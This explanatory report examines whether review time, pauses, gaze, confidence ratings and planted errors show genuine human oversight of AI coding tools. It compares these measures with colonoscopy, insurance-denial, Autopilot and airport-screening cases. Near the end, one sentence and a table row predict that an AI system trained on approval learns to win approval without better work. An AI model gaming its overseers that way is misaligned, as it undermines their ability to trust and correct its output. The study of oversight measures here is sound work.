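Outcomes linked to the logs can show whether people and a system do well together, if the comparison is fair. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI tool, and independent physicians rated the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Ignoring good advice would have made these reductions smaller, but they don't show how much good advice clinicians ignored. The news site iAfrica reports that two patients who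 died during the study might have survived if clinicians had followed the alerts.

Knowing which overrides were right becomes more important if developers train systems on them. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes training on clinicians' overrides in chronic disease care, where the results of a decision appear within weeks or months. In the bail courts that Angelova and colleagues studied, a system trained on every override would have learned mostly from judges who were less accurate than the algorithm they overruled.

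## Do review time and activity show real evaluation?

An override log records what a reviewer decided. Telemetry also contains evidence of how they reached the decision, such as the time they took, the tests they ran, and their typing and mouse movements. If careful evaluation left a recognisable pattern in this data, a company could tell good oversight from bad without checking which decisions were right.

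In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked for such a pattern in an experiment with 36 people who could program in Python. Each did six short tasks with a coding agent that wrote code straight into the file. Participants could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs or question the agent. To finish a task, they had to pass automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality.

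The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In two of the six tasks, the code was correct. Two had a blatant defect, which made the checks fail and came with a comment pointing to the problem. The other two had a silent defect, which broke a stated requirement but passed the checks. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured heart activity and breathing, while the software logged their prompts, edits, test runs, keystrokes and cursor movements. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked it.

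Participants readily noticed the blatant defects. They fixed the silent defect in only 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result, or 39%.

### How 43 defects got through

In the billing task, the program should add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's version also left out refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might well not expose this defect. A test with a cancelled charge checks a real requirement but misses the defect, because the program handles cancellations correctly. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund exposes it, because the total should be zero and the program returns 50. The participant still has to see that 50 is wrong, correct the logic and confirm the repair.

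Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 tasks through these steps:

| What participants did | Tasks | Where defects got through |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the required checks | 71 | 6 tasks had no other checking |
| Checked something more | 65 | 23 had only generic checks |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 tested for a different problem |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | In 5, the participant misread the evidence |
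| Recognised the defect | 30 | In 4, the participant failed to fix it |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, at least one of them by reading and editing the code directly.

Participants did more than the required check in all 28 successes and in 37 of the 43 failures (86%). A company that logged only whether reviewers did any extra checking would therefore have recorded the same result for most failures as for every success.

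More than half of the failures came from generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In an ordinary log, that rerun looks the same as a run with the charge and the refund. The researchers could tell them apart because they read participants' messages and test inputs and knew where the defect was. Even so, when a second researcher independently coded a sample, the two agreed only 75% of the time. A company reviewing real work doesn't know the defect, so at best it could judge whether a test was relevant to the requirements, and five participants' tests were relevant but aimed at the wrong problem.

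Participants also got better at catching defects without checking more often. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, and their catch rate then rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. The share of tasks with extra checking barely changed, from about 92% to 91%. Participants seem to have chosen better tests and interpreted the results better. In the first round, they recognised the defect in 11 of the 15 tasks where they had produced evidence of it, compared with 19 of 20 in the second. Some of this improvement may be specific to an experiment, since one participant said that seeing how their solutions had done made them suspect a trap in the questions.

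The preceding task may matter as well. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the result holds up, a reviewer's vigilance can change within a couple of tasks, and a monthly average would not show that change.

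### Time on task

Several measures did differ between the defects that participants fixed and those they missed:

| Measure | Fixed | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 10.8 min | 5.8 min |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Thoroughness rating | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Confidence rating, first round | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence rating, second round | 4.22 | 3.94 |

Typing speed, deletions, and the distance and speed of cursor movements did not separate the two groups.

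The difference in time includes the time participants spent on repairs. Someone who finds a defect has to fix it and test the program again, while someone who misses it moves on. Suppose everyone examined the code for 5.8 minutes and a repair took another 5. Participants who caught the defect would average exactly 10.8 minutes and those who missed it 5.8, although everyone had evaluated the code for the same time. People therefore spend longer on the task partly because they caught the defect, and telling reviewers to take twice as long might achieve little.

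An experiment without repairs gives a better idea of how much of the difference comes from evaluation. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short Python functions, each with an AI-written assertion (a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false). The programmers only had to judge whether the assertion described the function correctly. Those who spotted a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, 27% longer than the 97 seconds taken by those who accepted it. In the coding tasks, the difference was 86%.

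Some of those 26 seconds may have come after the programmer became suspicious. In a follow-up study, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten people to think aloud. When participants thought an assertion was wrong, they often constructed an example that would make it fail, usually to confirm a judgement they had already made. However, rejecting an assertion isn't slow in itself, since programmers took about as long to wrongly reject a correct assertion (108 seconds) as to accept it (103 seconds). Time therefore distinguished good judgements from bad ones only when the assertion was wrong. To use it, a company would have to know already which assertions were wrong, and it could then check the judgements directly.

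Review time also depends on what is on the screen. When Kaufman and colleagues added an accurate explanation to an assertion, the average time rose from 94 to 115 seconds, but accuracy did not improve significantly. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) compared the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex with their own tool, which lets developers edit an agent's plan and comment on its parts. The 16 developers took longer with the new tool. They also directed more of their changes at what the software should do and how to verify it, so at least some of the added time probably went into better review. But if a company changed its review screen and review times rose, it could not tell from the times alone whether people were checking more or just had more to read and click.

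Someone who reviews quickly at one stage may review carefully at a later one. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, one of whom spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter". The two could look alike if only time on the plan screen were measured.

Very short times are more informative. Kaufman and colleagues discarded 18 answers as implausibly rushed because each took under 20 seconds. By the same reasoning, a developer who approves a 300-line change after three seconds has not read it on the approval screen. The minimum plausible time depends on the amount of text, since a person can read a two-word command in a second. Taking longer than the minimum shows only that the person had time to read.

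### Pauses

The large difference in time without typing (1.29 standard deviations) is consistent with people evaluating code when they aren't typing. But if both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a cut-off halfway between their averages would still misclassify about a quarter of the tasks. Some of the time without typing, like some of the time on task, may also result from finding the defect, because a participant who asks the agent for a repair has to wait for it.

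Time without typing is harder to interpret outside a laboratory. Participants in the experiment had little to do except the task. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one person described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked in the background, which a keyboard log cannot distinguish from reading.

Pauses can also be a sign of strain. *When Help Hurts*, by Fan, Liu, Pan and Zhang, counts them as part of "verification load", the work of checking and repairing what an AI assistant produces. CHI 2026 map, a site that reviews papers from that year's CHI conference on human-computer interaction, summarises the experiment. Sixty people did three Python tasks, without AI or with the same model behind three different interfaces. AI help made them faster and more accurate, and lowered their workload. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and verification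 load accounted for part of the rise. The researchers calculated the load from failed code runs, the time before the first run, rewriting, pauses and switches between activities.

Many pauses could mean that the reviewer was thinking carefully, was tired and struggling with confusing code, or had left the desk. The verification-load index is useful for identifying interfaces that make checking laborious. It can't show whether the checking worked, because a reviewer may rewrite, rerun and pause many times without finding the error.

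### Accepting suggestions with the Tab key

In code completion, an AI suggests the next piece of code while someone types, and pressing Tab accepts it. A reviewer makes dozens of these small decisions in an hour, so telemetry can record many more decisions than it could from one review of a finished task. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built Clover, a completion tool that records each decision a student makes. It occasionally plants a suggestion that conflicts with what the student is trying to do, such as decreasing a counter that should increase. Students fail this attention check if they accept the suggestion and don't immediately edit or delete it.

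The researchers analysed data from 55 students in a first-year Java course, who had an hour to solve one problem and did not know about the planted lines. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab also tended to fail a larger share of attention checks (ρ = 0.73, on a rank correlation scale from −1 to 1). Students with longer dwell time, the time between a suggestion appearing and their next action, tended to fail fewer checks, but the correlation was weak (ρ = −0.26). With 55 students, a correlation of that size is borderline statistically significant.

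Much of the 0.73 correlation between acceptance rate and failed attention checks comes from how the two rates are measured, so it does not by itself show that students who accept more suggestions evaluate less. Clover counts planted lines when it calculates the acceptance rate, so pressing Tab on one raises both rates. More importantly, anyone who accepts everything accepts the planted lines too. Suppose three students accept suggestions at random, one 10% of the time, another 50% and the third 90%. On average, they will fail 10%, 50% and 90% of the attention checks. Those averages correlate perfectly with the students' acceptance rates, although none of the three evaluates anything.

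To find out who evaluates better, the researchers would need each student's d′, which is calculated from separate acceptance rates for sound and planted suggestions. A student who rejects nearly everything can have a lower d′ than one who fails more attention checks.

None of Clover's measures correlated strongly with the number of tests a student's finished program passed. The correlation was −0.10 for Tab acceptance and −0.17 for failed attention checks. The strongest was 0.26, for how often students ran their code. For dwell time, Hutchison and colleagues report −0.17 in their results but describe a slightly positive relationship in their discussion. With a correlation that small, the true value could easily be zero. The number of tests passed was also a crude measure of performance, since 22 students passed every test and some others wrote programs that did not compile.

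Another reason to expect weak links is that a student can accept a bad line, run the program, see a wrong result and correct the line ten minutes later. Clover counts this as a failed attention check, but the error never reaches the finished program. Students with shorter dwell times ran their code more often (ρ = −0.47), and Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some accepted lines quickly and relied on running the code to check the logic. Dwell time is also ambiguous, because an experienced programmer may recognise a bad suggestion at a glance, while a beginner may stare at it without understanding it.

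### Confidence, effort and thoroughness

Reviewers' stated confidence, which a product could also collect, reveals very little. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the silent defect. Seeing their results after the first round did not measurably improve how well their confidence matched their success.

The programmers who judged assertions were no better at knowing when they were wrong. They caught 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly. The assertions came from old models, and newer ones might contain different errors, but this doesn't explain why people felt equally sure of their good and bad judgements.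 Kaufman and colleagues also found that average confidence rose from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25 with explanations that left out one of an assertion's conditions. Accuracy was lower with these incomplete explanations than with exact ones. A tool that describes its own work loosely could therefore raise its users' confidence ratings while making them worse reviewers.

People misjudge their effort too. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 students read Java code with and without an AI chatbot. Every three to five seconds, a small motor vibrated against the student's arm or shoulder, and the student pressed a button. Slower responses indicate that the main task is taking up more attention. Responses were 11.2% slower with the chatbot, yet the students rated their workload the same. Their understanding did not detectably improve, but most scored near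 the maximum either way, so the experiment could hardly have shown a gain. A direct measure of mental effort would have made students look more engaged when they used the chatbot, even though some reported skimming the code or reading the chatbot's explanation instead.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative than ratings of confidence. In the silent-defect experiment, the sixteen participants who caught one defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the task where they caught the defect. When people rated themselves higher than they usually did, they had also tended to spend longer and run more tests than usual. But people who generally gave high ratings did not spend longer or test more than people who generally gave low ones. A "4" from one developer and a "3" from another are therefore weak evidence of which one checked more carefully.

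These ratings, like time on task, may partly be a consequence of success. Participants rated themselves after they had finished, and someone who has just found a defect has good reason to feel thorough. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of people who build software with AI, respondents who said they read the AI's code carefully also reported fewer bad outcomes. But the same person supplied both answers, and the link may partly reflect general conscientiousness. The study's interviews give more specific evidence that reading the code helps. Some faults didn't show when the software was demonstrated, including a fix that silently disabled checks on user input, and only participants who had set aside time to read the code caught them.

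### Gaze and the body

Eye tracking can show whether someone is looking at the code, but in the silent-defect experiment it could not reliably show whether they were evaluating it. Across all 71 tasks, participants' eyes came to rest less often when they fixed the defect (147 times a minute) than when they missed it (167). But the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other had about 7 more of these fixations per minute in the task where they succeeded. The overall comparison had mixed differences between people with differences between careful and careless work. After Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the length of the task and its place in the session, the link between fixation rate and success within each person was still positive, but too uncertain to rely on.

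The heart and breathing measures from the watch did not differ reliably between correct and defective code, or between caught and missed defects. They changed mainly over the session, as participants settled in. The glasses also contained a pulse sensor, but its signal was too noisy to use. Averages over a whole task may hide brief reactions, so a person's heartbeat may still change at the moment they notice an error.

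Older research on programmers may be a poor guide to interpreting biometric data from AI-assisted work. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, recorded brain activity, gaze, skin conductance and heart rate while people in Bari and Copenhagen programmed with and without AI. Skin conductance was associated with performance in the early and middle parts of the work when people programmed without AI, but not when they used it. The researchers therefore advise validating such measures again before applying them to AI-assisted work.

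### Comparing people with themselves

Review time depends on the reviewer's usual pace, the difficulty of the task, any extra scrutiny and any repairs. All four affect whether a review meets a universal threshold, such as a seven-minute minimum, so the threshold would fail as a test of scrutiny even if nobody left the window open to get around it.

The silent-defect tasks show that review time is hard to interpret without accounting for difficulty. Participants spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the billing task and fixed the defect in 75% of cases. In another task, the program had to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, but the agent's version also merged back-to-back classes. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on that task, and only 1 of 12 fixed the defect. A rule requiring at least seven minutes of review would reject the typical billing review and approve the typical timetable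 review.

Differences in pace cause a similar problem. Suppose one developer usually takes 4 minutes to review a change of a certain size and another takes 10. If the first spends 7 minutes on such a change and the second spends 8, the first is probably being unusually careful and the second is probably hurrying. A threshold of 7.5 minutes would misjudge both developers. Comparing each developer with their own average gets both right, because it removes the difference in pace. This also explains how thoroughness ratings could be informative about one person's tasks but not about differences between people.

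A personal baseline should come from similar work, because tasks differ. It also doesn't show whether a reviewer has the skill to find defects. A beginner who spends twice as long as usual may still not know which test to run. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Kaufman and colleagues, however, found no evidence that programming experience helped people judge assertions.

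A personal baseline also misses lasting habits and can miss gradual changes. A developer who has always skimmed will never deviate from it. If a developer's review time falls by 2% a week, it will be down to about a third of the original after a year, but no week will look unusual compared with the one before. Comparing against a fixed earlier period would reveal the decline, but the decline could also come from the developer getting to know the code.

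A deviation from the baseline is therefore more useful to the reviewer than to a manager who wants to rank a team. If a developer has spent far less time than usual on a change to the billing code and has run only the supplied example, the tool could point this out before they approve it. The developer knows whether they checked the change elsewhere and can look again if they didn't. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test such prompts, and their results do not show that software can detect poor oversight as it happens.

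## What happens when these measures become targets?

A tool that warns developers about unusually quick reviews works best when they have no reason to fool it. They gain a reason when a manager uses review times to rank people, or a company publishes them to show that its oversight works. The danger is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

When a measure becomes a target, people can meet it without changing how they work. For example, a developer who has to spend at least a minute on each review can open the change, answer an email and then click "approve".

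A measure can also fail when nobody changes their behaviour, because selecting on it weakens its correlation with what it was meant to measure. Suppose that review time depends equally on how careful people are and on unrelated things, such as how slowly they read. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the correlation between time and care is 0.71. If a company keeps only the slowest tenth of its reviewers, they will on average be more careful than the rest, but they will also be slower readers, and the correlation among them will be only 0.38. Similarly, a company might try ten designs for a permission prompt and keep the one with the highest rejection rate. That design may help people recognise danger, or it may just have the most alarming wording.

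### Colonoscopy: minutes spent looking

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera to the far end of the colon and checks the lining for growths called polyps while pulling the camera back out. The doctor looks especially for adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer. A missed adenoma is an escaped error, and it may stay unknown unless cancer appears years later.

In a colonoscopy, the withdrawal time is the time the doctor spends pulling the camera out. An influential study followed 12 experienced gastroenterologists in Rockford, Illinois. NEJM Clinician reports that those whose withdrawal times averaged at least six minutes found more adenomas than the others, including more large ones. US professional societies recommend an average of at least six minutes when the doctor takes no tissue.

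One institution went further and asked all 42 of its doctors who perform colonoscopies to spend at least seven minutes withdrawing the scope. *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (Sawhney et al., 2008) covers 23,910 procedures there. Among procedures without treatment, the share that met the minimum rose from 65% to almost 100%. The doctors found 48 polyps per 100 procedures at the start, and this rate did not measurably increase, either overall or for any polyp size.

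The doctors took longer, and there is no sign that they faked their times, but the added minutes didn't produce more findings. NEJM Clinician asks whether long withdrawal times improve detection or are only markers of a thorough examination. If careful doctors take longer because they look behind every fold, a rule that makes hasty doctors take longer may not make them look more carefully.

The study doesn't rule out a small benefit, though. It had no comparison group, and most examinations already met the minimum. If the rule had helped doctors find 10% more polyps in the other 35% of examinations, the overall ratio would have risen only from 48 to about 50 per 100.

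Longer inspection can help in other circumstances. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* cites a trial in which Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 1,027 patients to a minimum withdrawal time of six or nine minutes. Doctors found adenomas in 27.1% of the six-minute group and 36.6% of the nine-minute group. The Rockford doctors set themselves a target of eight minutes, two for each segment of the colon. One of them told HealthDay that polyp detection had increased dramatically among all the group's physicians. This is the group's assessment of its own policy, but a target for each segment at least links the time spent to the parts of the colon being inspected.

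Time and detection are linked partly because detection adds time. Removing a polyp takes time, just as repairing a defect in code does. In a trial that excluded the time spent removing polyps and cleaning the colon, each additional minute was associated with 6% higher odds of finding an adenoma. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* estimates 14% higher odds per minute, but its records still included some of the time spent on treatment, and that time probably explains part of the difference.

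Procedure time is also only weakly correlated with detection of the largest polyps. In *Evaluation of polyp detection in relation to procedure time*, which covers 10,159 colonoscopies, the correlation between procedure time and polyp yield was 0.64 for polyps of all sizes, 0.42 for those over 10 millimetres and 0.20 for those over 20. A hospital that selected its slowest doctors would therefore gain less in detecting large polyps, which are likely to matter most when missed.

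### Colonoscopy: what the doctor finds

The adenoma detection rate is the share of a doctor's screening colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma or cancer. A laboratory must confirm each finding, so a doctor can't raise the rate by removing harmless tissue. If we treat each patient as one item, the rate corresponds to πh, so a hospital can use it to compare doctors who see similar patients.

Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, checked the adenoma detection rate against escaped errors. They used records of 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 gastroenterologists, whose detection rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%, and counted 712 cancers diagnosed between six months and ten years after an examination.

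Patients of doctors in the top fifth were about half as likely to get such a cancer as patients of doctors in the bottom fifth (hazard ratio 0.52), after adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses and the reason for the examination. Their risk of a fatal one was 62% lower. Each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer. This is consistent with the hazard ratio, because typical doctors in the top and bottom fifths were 22 points apart and 0.97²² is about 0.51. Corley and colleagues estimate that if the lowest-scoring doctors matched the highest-scoring ones, they might prevent one additional cancer over ten years for every 213 colonoscopies.

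Doctors with high detection rates may also do other things better, so comparing doctors doesn't prove that raising a rate prevents cancer. *Increased Rate of Adenoma Detection Associates With Reduced Risk of Colorectal Cancer* instead looked at individual doctors whose rates rose, and found a lower risk of cancer and death. The rate also seems to have stayed informative after it became a recommended measure. US specialists proposed it in 2002, according to MDedge, and the examinations Corley and colleagues studied took place between 1998 and 2010.

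Doctors could game even this rate, because an examination that finds one adenoma counts the same as one that finds five. Suppose two doctors each examine 100 patients, 30 of whom have two adenomas. One doctor finds all 60. The other stops looking carefully after finding the first in each patient and misses the other 30. Both have a detection rate of 30%. Corley and colleagues don't report anyone doing this. The average number of confirmed adenomas per examination would reveal the difference, since it would be 0.6 for the first doctor and 0.3 for the second.

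### Insurance: a signature on every denial

Many US states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The doctor's signature on the denial is supposed to show that this review took place.

In 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. A system called PxDx flagged claims in which the test or procedure didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses. Company documents showed that doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

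A denial signed in a second may still be correct, because some mismatches are good reasons not to pay. The number of successful appeals would not show how many denials were wrong, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If 20% of denials were wrong and a random 5% of patients appealed, even perfect appeal decisions would reverse only 1% of denials. One patient, a physician, appealed after Cigna rejected his claim for a $350 blood test. Cigna turned down his first appeal, and seven months after the test an outside doctor found that it was justified.

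Cigna also tracked how fast its doctors handled cases that nurses had prepared for them. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a monthly dashboard that scored each doctor. Rucker and Armstrong reproduced 87% of the scores by multiplying the number of cases of each type by the minutes allotted to that type, then dividing by the hours worked. By this formula, a doctor who spends eight minutes on every case allotted four minutes scores 50%, regardless of how many errors she catches.

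Debby Day, a Cigna doctor with a low score, said she found serious mistakes in the files, such as a newborn's case listed under the mother's name. Correcting them took time. In 2020 Cigna put her on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%. She said she and others asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell them. Day said some colleagues kept up by pasting in the nurse's wording for a denial and moving on, which people at Cigna called "click and close".

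Cigna disputes much of this. It said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, that doctors' pay did not depend on denials or handling time, and that it would not tolerate "click and close". But in one email Rucker and Armstrong quote, Day's boss named transaction volume as a factor in raises and bonuses.

A congressional committee and the Department of Labor opened inquiries into PxDx, and patients sued. Cigna's insurance plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the plans did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court took the patients' allegations as true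 because it was deciding only whether the case could continue, and it dismissed some of their claims.

In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the patients' claims had broken federal benefits law. According to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides had mostly finished producing documents by August 2026 but had not yet argued whether the case should proceed as a class action. The ruling supports the principle that a click is not a decision, but what happened at Cigna is still in dispute.

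### Cars: hands on the wheel

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but drivers have to watch the road and be ready to take over. The 2020 Model 3 checked their attention with a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a while, the car showed a reminder, then stronger warnings, and eventually locked the driver out of Autopilot. A slight nudge of the wheel was enough to stop the reminder.

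Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed 14 people who used Autopilot for a month and had never used such a system before. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% from the first week to the fourth, while escalations to stronger warnings fell by 64% as drivers learned to respond in time. But during the alerts and in the ten seconds before and after them, drivers looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often than before.

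A carmaker that published only the escalations could have presented this as a large improvement in attention. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 14 drivers and 72 escalations, but the two trends are hard to reconcile with better supervision. The sensor also failed to detect some drivers' hands. About half of the alerts came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough.

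Drivers could pass Autopilot's hands-on-wheel check and still crash. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, examines 16 collisions with emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, 11 of which had detailed data. In all 11, the car had detected hands on the wheel before the impact, yet no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before it. In nine, the car gave no attention alert until the final minute before impact. Because NHTSA selected these cases because they were crashes, they don't show how often inattentive drivers pass the check.

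NHTSA's later analysis, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), gives a better idea of what the drivers missed. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with sufficient data, the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those 59, for more than ten. NHTSA concluded that drivers had crashed despite meeting Tesla's criteria for engagement.

Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to strengthen these controls. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This 98.8% completion rate measures how many cars Tesla updated, not how many drivers pay attention. NHTSA had already opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it, according to Auto Dealer Today. Teslarati reports that in preliminary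 tests with the car's camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the remedy. In September 2026, a member of Congress urged the regulator to act on misuse of Tesla's systems, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

### How AI oversight figures could be distorted

Similar distortions could affect usage telemetry from AI products. For each telemetry measure, a company can also record a companion measure that should show whether a change in the first reflects better oversight.

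| Who | Distortion | Companion measure | Documented or predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Wait before approving | Errors found later in approved work, compared by review time | Predicted; drivers adapted to a similar check |
| Reviewers | Reject a few harmless items | Share of rejections that an auditor finds justified | Predicted |
| Companies | Bundle many actions into one prompt | Actions per prompt and seconds per action | Predicted for agents; reported for denials at Cigna |
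| Companies | Change the default settings | Share of all actions that a person decided on | Changed defaults documented; use to improve a figure predicted |
| Companies | Redefine an intervention | Counts under the old and new definitions for the same months | Predicted for agents; loose definitions documented for driverless cars |
| AI systems | Learn to win approval | Independent checks of approved work | Predicted from how such training works |

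Review time is the easiest of these targets for reviewers to meet, because they can simply wait. A company that requires a minute per review should look at the distribution of times as well as the average. A cluster of reviews just above 60 seconds would suggest that reviewers were waiting for the minute to pass. If errors later turned up as often after longer reviews as after shorter ones, on comparable work, the added time probably achieved little.

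A reviewer who wants to look more critical can reject harmless commands. In the earlier log, the reviewer rejected 30 of 1,000 prompts, and 24 of those rejections were justified. If the reviewer rejects another 20 harmless commands, the rejection rate rises from 3% to 5%, but the justified share falls from 80% to 48%. This doesn't have to hold up any work, because the agent can propose the same command again and the reviewer can approve it. In the Seoul emergency department, doctors often appeared to heed an alert and then ordered the same drug again. A company could check for this by counting how many rejected commands run unchanged soon afterwards.

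Companies can change these figures without intending to mislead anyone. For example, bundling related actions into one prompt may spare users some needless prompts and help them see what the actions do together. But if a user takes ten seconds to approve a prompt covering 50 actions, the average time per prompt looks reasonable even though the time per action is only 0.2 seconds.

Changing a default can raise the rejection rate without users scrutinizing actions any more closely, just as allow-rules can, because both remove prompts that users would have approved. Reporting the share of all actions that a person decided on would make the change visible. If automatic approval becomes the default and a user who decided on 400 of every 1,000 actions now decides on 50, that share falls from 40% to 5%. Anthropic's move to auto mode is a documented example, though there is no evidence that Anthropic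 made it to improve a published figure.

The definition of an event matters as much as the default. NHTSA found that Tesla's telemetry mostly captured crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and that only 18% of police-reported crashes involve airbags. Tesla's published crash rates generally use the same narrow definition. A company that sells agents could likewise count an interruption only if the user abandons the task. Corrections after which the agent continued would no longer be counted, and the product would seem to need less supervision. Reporting counts under both definitions for a few months would separate the effect of the new definition from a change in behaviour.

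An AI system trained on people's approval can also become better at winning approval without doing better work.

Companion measures can become targets too. If a company rewards reviewers for the share of their rejections that are justified, reviewers can raise their scores by rejecting only the most blatant errors. A reviewer who makes 5 rejections, all justified, has a perfect score but catches 19 fewer errors than a reviewer who makes 30 rejections, 24 of them justified. The company therefore needs to track the number of justified rejections as well as their share. It also needs someone other than the reviewer to judge whether each rejection was justified, just as the adenoma detection rate relies on laboratory confirmation rather than the judgment of the doctor who removed the tissue.

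## Can planted errors measure the catch rate?

An auditor normally has to search approved work for errors to find out what reviewers missed. A company can avoid that search by planting errors itself. It knows where each one is, so it can count the catches and misses, whatever the error rate of the ordinary work.

A catch rate measured this way can also be used to estimate how many real errors the reviewer missed, which the log doesn't show. In the log of 1,000 prompts, the reviewer rejected 30, and 24 of those rejections were justified. If the same reviewer catches 60% of planted errors, and real errors are equally hard to notice, then there were about 40 real errors and the reviewer missed 16. If real errors are harder to notice and the reviewer catches only 30% of them, there were about 80 and the reviewer missed 56. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how closely the planted errors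 resemble real ones.

### How a test works

Suppose a company wants to test developers who approve a coding agent's commands by hand. It first chooses types of error that would matter if approved, preferably from its own incidents. These might include deleting branches that colleagues still use or sending a password to an outside server. Someone writes several versions of each, and a second person confirms that they are errors.

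The software plants errors at random moments during ordinary work. Developers know that tests take place, but they aren't warned before each one. Each error has to suit the session, because a command to erase a customer database would stand out if the developer had only asked for a different font.

Approving a planted command must have no real consequence, so the software displays the command but never runs it. The draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes this kind of "habituation testing" for people who approve agents' actions at financial institutions, using wrong but harmless actions that the system intercepts. Blocking the command may not be enough, because a developer who answers "yes, and don't ask again" would create a real allow-rule, which the software must also discard. A planted fault in a code change must be removed before anyone merges the change.

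The software records the text on the screen, the answer, how long the answer took and when in the session it came. The company should decide beforehand what counts as a catch. A developer who approves a command and stops the agent two seconds later is too late to prevent a real deletion but in time to correct a faulty line of code.

Afterwards, the software tells the developer that the command was a test. Without that message, they might spend an hour investigating why the agent tried to send out a password, or blame the agent for something it never did.

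The company also needs a false-alarm rate, and Ghanem recommends matched controls without flaws. For the branch deletion, a control could be a similar command that deletes only branches nobody needs any more. If a developer rejects the controls almost as often as the planted errors, a high catch rate shows only that the developer tends to reject commands.

### Airport X-ray screening

Airports have planted errors for more than twenty years. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the machine shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. If it wasn't, staff examine the bag further. A screener who misses a fictional item gets a message saying so. Airports typically project such images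 onto 1% to 4% of bags.

The largest body of evidence comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They also had the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which the airport sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test. That would raise a screener's chance of finding it from the average of 79% to about 85%.

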